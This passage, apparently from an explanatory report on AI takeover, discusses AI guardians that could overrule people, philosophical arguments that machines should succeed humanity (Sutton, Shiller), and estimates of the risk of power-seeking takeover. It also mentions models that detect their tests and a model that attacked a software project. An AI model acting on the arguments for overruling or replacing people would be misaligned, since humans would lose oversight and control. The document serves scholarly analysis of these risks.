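Pettit also offers an "eyeball test" of freedom, which citizens pass if they can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects that people would instead try to please the machine, as dogs try to please their owners.

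People might lose any one of three things while keeping the other two. *Welfare* is how well their lives go, *control* is how far their decisions determine what happens, and *freedom from domination* means that no one can overrule them at will.

| | Welfare | Control | Freedom from domination |
|---|---|---|---|
| A kind guardian decides everything | Kept | Lost | Lost |
| A guardian could take over, but always does what people decide | Kept | Kept while the guardian allows it | Lost |
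| Many machines crowd people out, and none is in charge | Possibly kept | Lost | Possibly kept |
| People govern themselves badly | Lost | Kept | Kept |

Sparrow's argument is strongest against the guardian that always does what people decide, because nothing is wrong with that guardian if we consider only welfare and control. The argument applies less well to many machines crowding people out, since domination, as Pettit defines it, requires somebody who dominates.

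In *Freedom, AI and God*, the philosopher Morgan Luck (2024) replies that the argument proves too much. God could interfere in any human choice and nobody could overthrow God, so by Sparrow's reasoning we should hope that God does not exist, however good God is. Luck considers whether God's goodness, or an inability to want evil, would make a difference, and finds that Sparrow's answers apply equally to God.

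Luck then questions whether we should want complete freedom from domination. He imagines people who live in luxury thanks to a friendly superintelligence, become corrupt, and decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten them. A machine that can never act against human wishes would let them destroy or dominate all other sentient life, while one that can would stop them. Luck prefers the second machine, and concludes that we should want only as much freedom as still allows someone to stop us for the right reasons. Parents have this power over their children, and few people would want to abolish it. The University of Cambridge's *Living with artificial intelligence* similarly suggests that morally better machines might stop us from favouring our own tribes, and that losing the freedom to behave badly is not always a loss.

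Luck's example shows that other things can outweigh freedom from domination, and Sparrow allows that in some circumstances we should agree to become pets. But it doesn't show that we lose nothing by living under such power. God is also good by definition, whereas we would have to find out whether a machine was good, and capable models can already detect many of our tests. Even a small chance each year that a guardian would turn bad would add up over the centuries, and nobody could then remove the guardian. Sparrow would object even to a guardian that was certain to stay kind. That objection is much harder to defend than an objection to a guardian whose kindness we cannot check. Luck himself is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to have this power.

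### The case for replacement

People who welcome machines as successors usually rely on some version of this argument:

1. Human beings matter because they have a valuable property, such as reason or the capacity for well-being, not because they belong to a particular species.
2. Machines could have more of this property than people do.
3. It makes no moral difference whether a being was born or built, or whether it consists of cells or silicon.
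4. A world of such machines could therefore be better than a world of people, and replacing people could be good.

Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's heirs. In *Mind Children* (1988), he foresaw a world in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". In his 1995 essay *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, he predicted that robots would surpass humanity in mind and body within about fifty years. *Robot* (1999) presents intelligent machines as "children of our minds" that will learn our skills and share our goals and values. He also expected many people to join them by moving their own minds into computers.

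The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who pioneered *reinforcement learning* (training AI through rewards), argues mainly that succession is inevitable. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he gave an argument in four steps: no organisation represents humanity or can decide how to run the world; researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works; they will not stop at the human level; and over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. He concludes that power will pass to AI or to people whom AI has enhanced.

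Even if all four steps are right, succession could be inevitable without being good, as ageing has been so far. Sutton has separate reasons for welcoming succession. He sees the universe as passing through four stages, from dust to stars, planets, life and finally designed beings, and thinks we should be proud to bring about the last. In his February 2026 talk *The future of AI*, he recommended embracing AI with courage and a sense of adventure. At an event described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he also argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. If he is right, permanently limiting a machine's desires to protect our freedom might wrong the machine.

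The most careful argument comes from the philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He assumes that we will be able to build minds that have every morally relevant feature of our own, including consciousness, but lack human failings such as cruelty, unreasonable desires and bodily decay. He then asks what we owe to the future.

Suppose we burn cheap fuel and leave a much hotter world. Different policies would have led different couples to meet, so the people living in that world would not otherwise have existed and cannot complain that we made them worse off. Yet most of us would think we had acted wrongly, so it must matter how well future people live, whoever they turn out to be. Shiller argues that if we should not make the future much worse for our own small benefit, we should also make it much better when doing so requires only a small sacrifice from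 us, even if this changes who will live in it.

Machines might use limited resources better than people do. If the land and energy that support one person with a well-being of 10 could support five machines with a well-being of 20 each, the machines would produce ten times as much well-being. Shiller concludes that, once this is possible, the good and decent thing would be to arrange our own extinction. He means that each generation could be smaller than the last, not that anyone should die early. If every couple had one child, eight billion people would dwindle to one or two in about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years.

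Shiller answers three possible objections. The first is that hardship may give life depth. He replies that we could give machines whatever hardships are good for them, and that humans are unlikely to have exactly the right amount by luck. The second is that medicine might perfect human beings instead, but he thinks starting afresh will probably be easier than repairing bodies that nobody designed for repair. The third is that humans add to the variety of the world. He replies that machines could be more varied still, and that a few small communities of humans would be enough to preserve the species.

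Machine successors could coexist with people. John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that creating such beings could make human lives more meaningful, partly because humanlike lives would continue after our own. That reason would still hold if our human descendants lived alongside these machines.

### Intelligence, consciousness and moral standing

The argument depends on which property is supposed to matter. Shiller's version requires conscious machines, because a machine that feels nothing has no well-being in his sense. Sutton's admiration for designed intelligence does not obviously depend on consciousness. A ratiocentrist could also admire an unconscious machine's discoveries, but would have to explain how anything could go well or badly *for* the machine.

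Shiller argues that if artificial neurons do the same work as natural ones, and together produce the same behaviour, we have much the same reason to think the machine has experiences as we have to think animals do. This argument is more persuasive for a close copy of a brain than for a language model, which may talk like a person because it has learned from human writing. Shiller himself calls it very reasonable to think that we can never know whether we have created a mind.

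Uncertainty about whether machines are conscious is a reason to wait before replacing people with them. Suppose humanity's future is worth 1, and the machines' future is worth 10 if they are conscious and nothing otherwise. With a 20% chance that they are conscious, replacing people now has an expected value of 2, so someone who cared only about expected value would do it despite an 80% chance of losing everything. But finding out first, and replacing people only if the machines are conscious, has an expected value of 2.8, minus the value lost to the delay. If the future may last millions of years, even a century of research would take up very little of it. Waiting loses this advantage only if research could never settle the question.

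Having more of the valuable property might not give machines higher standing than people. Schwitzgebel, in *Superhuman Moral Standing*, describes three ways in which it might:

- They could have much more of something that already matters, such as pleasure, rationality or creativity.
- They could have a valuable capacity that we cannot even conceive of. Sea turtles can feel pain but cannot understand cryptocurrency, and there may be something equally far beyond us that deserves a higher kind of consideration.
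- They could be impossible to count. If one mind can split into a hundred and merge again, it is unclear whether it should weigh as much as one person, a hundred or something in between.

Schwitzgebel points out a problem with the idea that having more of the property brings higher standing. We do not think that people with stronger feelings or greater rationality deserve more consideration than others. This suggests a threshold above which everyone is equal. Superhuman machines would then be our equals unless they had so much more of the property that the difference became one of kind. They might also deserve more weight in practice without having higher formal status, as when utilitarians favour humans over mice because humans can have richer experiences.

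The threshold is a good reply to the claim that machines' interests should override ours, but not to Shiller's argument, which requires only that machines would have better lives. Two possible children would have equal standing, but most parents would rather have a child who would be healthy than one who would live in constant pain.

We have no way to check whether machines have a capacity that we can't conceive of. They might tell us that they have it, but machines without it might say the same thing to get our resources.

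### Successors as children

Moravec and Sutton both compare machines to children, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that origin makes no difference. Few people would feel the pride that Sutton recommends if happy, brilliant aliens arrived to replace us. Anyone who feels proud of machines because we made them thinks that their origin matters. If origin matters, it may also matter that human children continue our families and ways of life in a sense that machines would not.

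Shiller regards our attachment to humanity as a bias, like favouring one's own sex or race. The comparison is fair for people who deny that machines matter at all, but less fair for those who merely care more about their own species. Parents don't wrong other children by refusing to exchange their daughter for a happier one, and people who love humanity might say something similar about our species. Critics can answer that racists have also appealed to kinship. Calling all these attachments biases, as proponents of the replacement argument do, does not settle which of them are acceptable.

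Seeing AIs as our offspring would not make it safe for them to succeed us. When Sutton suggested that we could choose to see them this way, Patel answered that the Nazis were human too, and that nobody would be comfortable handing power to a future generation of Nazis. Patel thought we should give AI good values, as parents try to do with their children, without planning its whole life. Sutton doubted that there are universal values everyone can agree on.

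### People who already exist

Existing people also have claims, since they want to go on living and many want children and grandchildren. Shiller says that his argument does not justify forcing replacement on them, and that a right to reproduce may leave them free to refuse. Sutton also told Patel that change should be voluntary, but he has elsewhere asked whether it would be "so bad" if AIs took over and killed us all.

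Shiller's principle does not protect existing people very well by itself. Under it, we should benefit future generations when we would lose *comparatively* little by doing so, and almost any loss looks small beside trillions of excellent lives. We need a separate principle, such as Kant's rule against using people merely as means, to rule out killing eight billion people for the sake of those lives. For example, a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others with her organs, even though five lives are worth more than one.

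If replacement has to be voluntary, it will probably never be complete. If 99% of people decided to have no children and the remaining 1% kept having enough to replace themselves, there would still be 80 million humans a thousand years from now. People would therefore share the world with machines unless everybody agreed to be replaced or somebody overruled those who refused. A superintelligence might persuade everybody, but we would then have to ask whether it had given them good reasons or manipulated them.

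### Successors with empty goals

In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the charge that they care only about humans. They say that they care about minds of every kind, including minds that run on transistors and have values quite unlike ours, and that humanity should build a superintelligence someday. They oppose building one soon because they expect it to kill everyone and leave nothing of value behind. They think it might not be conscious, and that even if it were, it would probably not want to fill the universe with flourishing minds. A mind that does not care about variety would take the resources that other civilisations need.

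Soares illustrates this with a parable. An engineer values complexity and expects an AI's goals to be complex, so he is not worried about AI. The AI then kills everyone, dismantles the stars and fills galaxies with puppet shows that satisfy some odd drives from its training. The shows are complex, in that no two puppets ever say the same thing, but nobody is watching. The AI never had feelings, and it has long since had itself taken apart to make more shows.

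How likely this is depends on how badly training goes wrong, and Yudkowsky and Soares are among the most pessimistic. A machine that learned from human writing might absorb enough of our values to create something worthwhile, as Moravec expected, but people who welcome replacement cannot just assume that it would. Shiller's conclusion applies to machines whose makers have succeeded in designing them to live well, so it does not support a race to build machines before anyone knows how to do that.

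A ratiocentrist can also call the puppet shows a catastrophe. On Kant's version of ratiocentrism, the AI has killed billions of persons for the sake of things. For someone who cares only about how much intelligence there is, nearly everything of value is gone, since the probes that maintain the shows hardly ever think. Other empty goals could easily lead to the same loss of intelligence. Thinking uses energy, so once a machine has worked out the best way to make paperclips or puppets, it has a reason to spend that energy on making them.

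The opposite case is harder for a ratiocentrist, who judges a successor by its intelligence alone. A machine that turned the solar system into hardware for calculating digits of π would never stop computing, and it might keep the ability to do science, mathematics or philosophy without ever using it. If only the ability matters, the machine's victory is a success. A ratiocentrist who finds that absurd must also judge a successor by what it uses its intelligence for.

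## What can be said about how likely the scenarios are

To decide how much effort to put into preventing a catastrophe, people need at least a rough idea of how likely it is. There are two main ways to estimate this. One is to break a scenario into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply. The other is to ask many people how likely the outcome is and take the median or the average.

### Multiplying the steps

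In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that machines with goals of their own will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He divided the scenario into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming that all the earlier steps had happened.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, and afford, AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
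| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that people still want to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith called the result of about 5% unstable and subjective. In May 2022, he raised it to more than 10%.

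Modest changes to the probability of each step change the product a lot. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises the total to 12%, and subtracting ten from each lowers it to 1.8%. No evidence could show that the third step's probability is 40% and not 50%, yet doubts of that size about these five steps change the total almost sevenfold. Carlsmith's own low and high figures gave totals from about 1% to about 40%.

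Events since 2021 have nearly settled the first two steps. AI now beats the best humans at some kinds of research and persuasion, it works as an agent, and companies compete to sell it. If we set both steps to 100% and keep the other four figures, the product is 9.9%. Those four figures need not change, because they already assume that the first two steps happen. However, the arrival of such systems in the 2020s could justify raising them, since it leaves more years before 2070 for something to go wrong.

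The number of steps can also bias the result, because people hesitate to call anything nearly certain. Someone who never gives a step more than 90% will give a ten-step argument at most 35%, even if every step is certain. As a check, Carlsmith compressed his argument into three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He didn't think this proved much, since he was already used to thinking in six steps.

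A chain of this kind covers only one route to catastrophe. Carlsmith left out scenarios in which AI gives power to the wrong people, and those in which misaligned machines do irreparable harm without seeking power. Suppose there are four routes, each with a probability of 5%. If they are independent, the chance that at least one of them happens is 1 − 0.95<sup>4</sup>, or 18.5%. If each rules out the others, it is 20%. If they all happen together or not at all, it is 5%. The total is at least the probability of the most likely route, so an estimate for one route is a minimum for the total.

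### Asking experts

Researchers have surveyed experts about machine takeover since the early 1970s, when the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. About half of those who answered the question about takeover thought the risk was negligible, and most of the others thought it was substantial.

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) recount Michie's poll and report their own from 2012 and 2013, which 170 of 549 people answered. They asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. Respondents gave an average of 18% to the worst, "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The average was 24% among people who had attended conferences on general AI, but 8% among the most-cited AI researchers.

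In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 89 experts and 80 *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting events. According to a post that Hadshar wrote with the institute, the AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Superforecasters built their records on questions that were resolved fairly soon, so nobody knows how well they can predict events as far off as 2100. The AI experts know more about AI, but some may have become experts because they were worried about it.

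A larger survey in 2023 asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A minority with very high estimates pulled up the mean. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports these figures alongside those from an audience at Harvard that was asked nearly the same question. The audience's mean was 50.5%, probably in part because people who attend an event about existential risk are unusually worried about it.

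Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the 2023 question. Asking an open question is one way to avoid suggesting an answer. A team at University College London asked AI researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?", and Karanam reports the results in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

Only 3.4% of the 3,718 answers mentioned existential risk, and another 4% mentioned alignment and control. Malicious use, misuse and misinformation each came up more often. But the results don't conflict, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about fraud or lost jobs.

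### The latest estimates

The most recent figures come from a panel of computer scientists, economists and other specialists, which had 339 experts when *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) described it. In May and June 2026, the organisers asked the panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median answers for a future of slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and one of rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

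| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In mathematics, AI has already exceeded the slow scenario by settling problems that people had failed to solve for decades. The rapid scenario also requires machines to match the best humans at physical work, which they do not yet do.

These figures are not estimates of existential catastrophe, because they count a disaster that killed a billion people even if humanity recovered, but exclude a permanent loss of control that killed no one. The estimates also depend heavily on the threshold. When the same survey asked about an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, the experts' median was 62%.

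MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* also uses a low threshold for a "catastrophic" outcome. More than $100 billion of damage is enough, so Hurricane Katrina, which cost about $160 billion in 2021 dollars, would have qualified. The paper's 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody took further precautions.

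### Why experts disagree

Better evidence could narrow the range of estimates if people disagree about facts, but not if they want different things. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of opinion. Experts in one group see AI as a tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves, while those in the other expect advanced AI to be an agent that develops its own drives, such as self-preservation.

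The least worried experts also knew the least about AI safety. About instrumental convergence, 63% of respondents knew only the name or had never heard of it. Field suggests explaining such concepts better, but worry may lead people to learn about them as well as result from it, since people who think a danger is imaginary seldom read about it. Only about a tenth of the people he contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship programme.

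*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first released in December 2025) used language models to turn what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI into chains of premises. It then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones and looked for the points where their chains first conflicted. Of these root disagreements, 40% were about causes, 26% about forecasts, 19% about present facts and 11% about values.

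One of their pairs is the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and thinks many good AI systems could contain the failures of a bad one. Yampolskiy expects systems to keep modifying themselves and thinks humanity would get no second chance.

Researchers can test claims about causes, and we will be able to check the forecasts as time passes, which is mildly encouraging. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an earlier, less encouraging attempt to bring 22 worried and sceptical people closer together. The worried group put the risk at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%, and Koçak and colleagues note that their views converged little over months of discussion.

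The small share of disagreements that were about values also depends on which podcast guests were speaking. Guests who all want humanity to survive will not disagree about whether it should, but a guest who welcomed machine successors might disagree with them.

### Doubts about the numbers

Hernández-Orallo pointed out that the risk from AI, unlike the risk from asteroids, can't be calculated from a past record. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and concluded that nobody can prove or disprove the futures those papers describe. Comparisons with past cases suggest opposite conclusions. Humanity has survived every technology it has invented, but many other species have fared badly since humans appeared. Carlsmith considers the comparison with other species suggestive but far from conclusive, partly because chimpanzees did nothing to steer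 human evolution, whereas people can steer the design of machines.

The lack of a historical record is a good reason to distrust any precise estimate of the risk, whether it is 5%, one in a million or zero. Field cites Yampolskiy's estimate of 99% and LeCun's view that the risk is effectively zero, and this objection applies to both. We can't avoid the question by refusing to give a number, because a government that spends nothing on prevention is acting as if the risk is small.

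Some of the same experts' shorter-term forecasts can soon be tested. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. The panel's median forecast for 2026 was $25 billion if AI progresses slowly and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly. Accurate forecasts on such questions would be a reason to take the panel more seriously, but only weak evidence that its forecasts for 2100 are reliable.

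Another objection is that surveys over-represent people who already worry. If 200 of 1,000 researchers are very worried, and 20% of them answer a survey but only 7.5% of the other 800 do, then 40 of the 100 respondents are very worried, twice the true share. Carlsmith admits that he and the people he talks to most about these issues are heavily selected for concern. Selection can also make worry look less common than it is, since people who think advanced AI is too dangerous to build may stay out of the field. The best remedy is to choose respondents for reasons unrelated to their views on AI risk, as the 2022 tournament did with its superforecasters. Their estimate was much lower than the AI experts', but it was still about one in 260.

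Critics also think that vivid stories make catastrophe seem more likely than it is. Bareis and colleagues found that many of the papers they reviewed use theatrical language and give machines human motives. Carlsmith has a similar worry about his own scenario, which feels to him like one very specific way things could go. Estimating the probability of each step and multiplying the results guards against this, but the same test applies to reassuring stories. For example, LeCun predicts that everyone will have an AI assistant that blocks manipulation as a spam filter blocks junk mail. For that to happen, the assistants must be good enough, loyal to their users and widely available.

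For their review, Bareis and colleagues searched for papers in September 2024, so they could not consider evidence from later tests, such as the one in which a model attacked a real software project. Some of the papers they criticise assume that dangerous machines must be conscious, but the main arguments for danger do not depend on that assumption.

Grba (2025) argues in *Insidious Imaginaries* that speculation about superintelligence serves the technology industry's ambitions and draws attention away from the harm that AI already does. A company may well gain from describing its product as powerful enough to end the world, but it may also gain from describing it as harmless, since harmless products need fewer rules. We should therefore check claims more carefully when the people making them stand to gain, whichever side they are on, but we can't conclude from their interests that they are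 wrong.

The sceptics' opponents also make mistakes. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) classifies sceptical arguments by the type of mistaken thinking behind them, which assumes that the sceptics are wrong. However, the paper correctly argues that people can prepare for events that are hard to predict, just as they buy fire extinguishers without knowing when a fire will start.

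### Whether narrow tools would cause a catastrophe first

Other sceptics think the danger is real but that superintelligence adds little to it. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, points out that a mind cut off from the world can't hurt anyone. It needs weapons, laboratories or at least a way to communicate, and people already control all of these. He expects people with narrow software tools to be able to cause a catastrophe before any superintelligence exists, because a superintelligence by definition includes the abilities of those tools.

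Sotos supports this with a calculation. If 3,000 people are each able to end civilisation, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year, civilisation has an even chance of lasting 231 years. A superintelligence no more dangerous than one of these people would shorten that period by only 28 days. If people have a 99% chance of ending civilisation within 20 years, a superintelligence can add at most one percentage point to that risk.

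The conclusion depends on assuming the superintelligence is about as dangerous as one person. Sotos also considers one with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year, which makes it as dangerous as about 50,000 people. Adding this machine to his 3,000 people shortens the 231 years to about 13. The machine adds little to the risk only if people are already extremely dangerous. With 180,000 such people, a figure Sotos also uses, civilisation would have an even chance of lasting less than four years, and the machine would shorten that time by less than a year. But if there had been that many people since 2015, civilisation would have had only about a 14% chance of reaching 2026. Its survival is some evidence that his figures for people are too high.

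Sotos also counts the collapse of civilisation as an existential threat, although survivors might rebuild. A machine trying to stay in control could prevent that. His calculation covers only destruction, so it doesn't apply to a slow loss of influence or to permanent rule by a few people.

He was right that dangerous abilities would arrive before superintelligence. But some of the most worrying hacking ability has come from general-purpose models rather than specialised tools, so work on narrow tools is harder to separate from work on general AI than he expected. His practical advice is still good, because safeguards on dangerous equipment work against any attacker, and even a highly intelligent machine would have to wait for supplies, which gives people time to stop it.

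### Early signs and measures that help in several scenarios

We can watch for early signs of each scenario without knowing which is most likely. Most of these signs could also have a harmless explanation.

| Scenario | Early sign | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One system pulls ahead | The time between model generations keeps shrinking, and one developer's lead keeps growing | A single breakthrough that rivals soon copy |
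| Machine agents crowd people out | AI makes more major decisions and spends more money without supervision | People have checked the results and can easily take the work back |
| A few people command the machines | Security forces adopt AI that answers to one leader, or officials keep the rules on access secret | Temporary secrecy during a war |
| Machines become guardians or successors | Institutions give machines powers that nobody can revoke | Technical limits that a later law could remove |

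Some measures would help in several scenarios. Safeguards on laboratories, weapons and power grids protect against terrorists, would-be dictators and misaligned machines. Independent inspections of the largest computing centres could reveal both a sudden acceleration in research and a system with a secret loyalty, although the inspectors would also need supervision. Hospitals, banks and ministries could keep enough trained staff to overrule their machines or work without them, but this would cost money every year that competitors could save by not doing it.

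That last problem is one reason MIT recommends enforceable rules instead of relying on voluntary action by companies. The experts in its study thought that governments and developers of general-purpose AI had the most responsibility for reducing the risks, and that users and the public were the most vulnerable to them.

Choosing between measures does not require ranking all the scenarios by likelihood. Suppose one measure would halve the risk from a single route, and another that costs the same would cut the risk from every route by a fifth. If the routes overlap little, the first is better only if its route accounts for more than 40% of the total risk. Someone who doubts that any route accounts for that much should choose the second, even without knowing which route is most dangerous.
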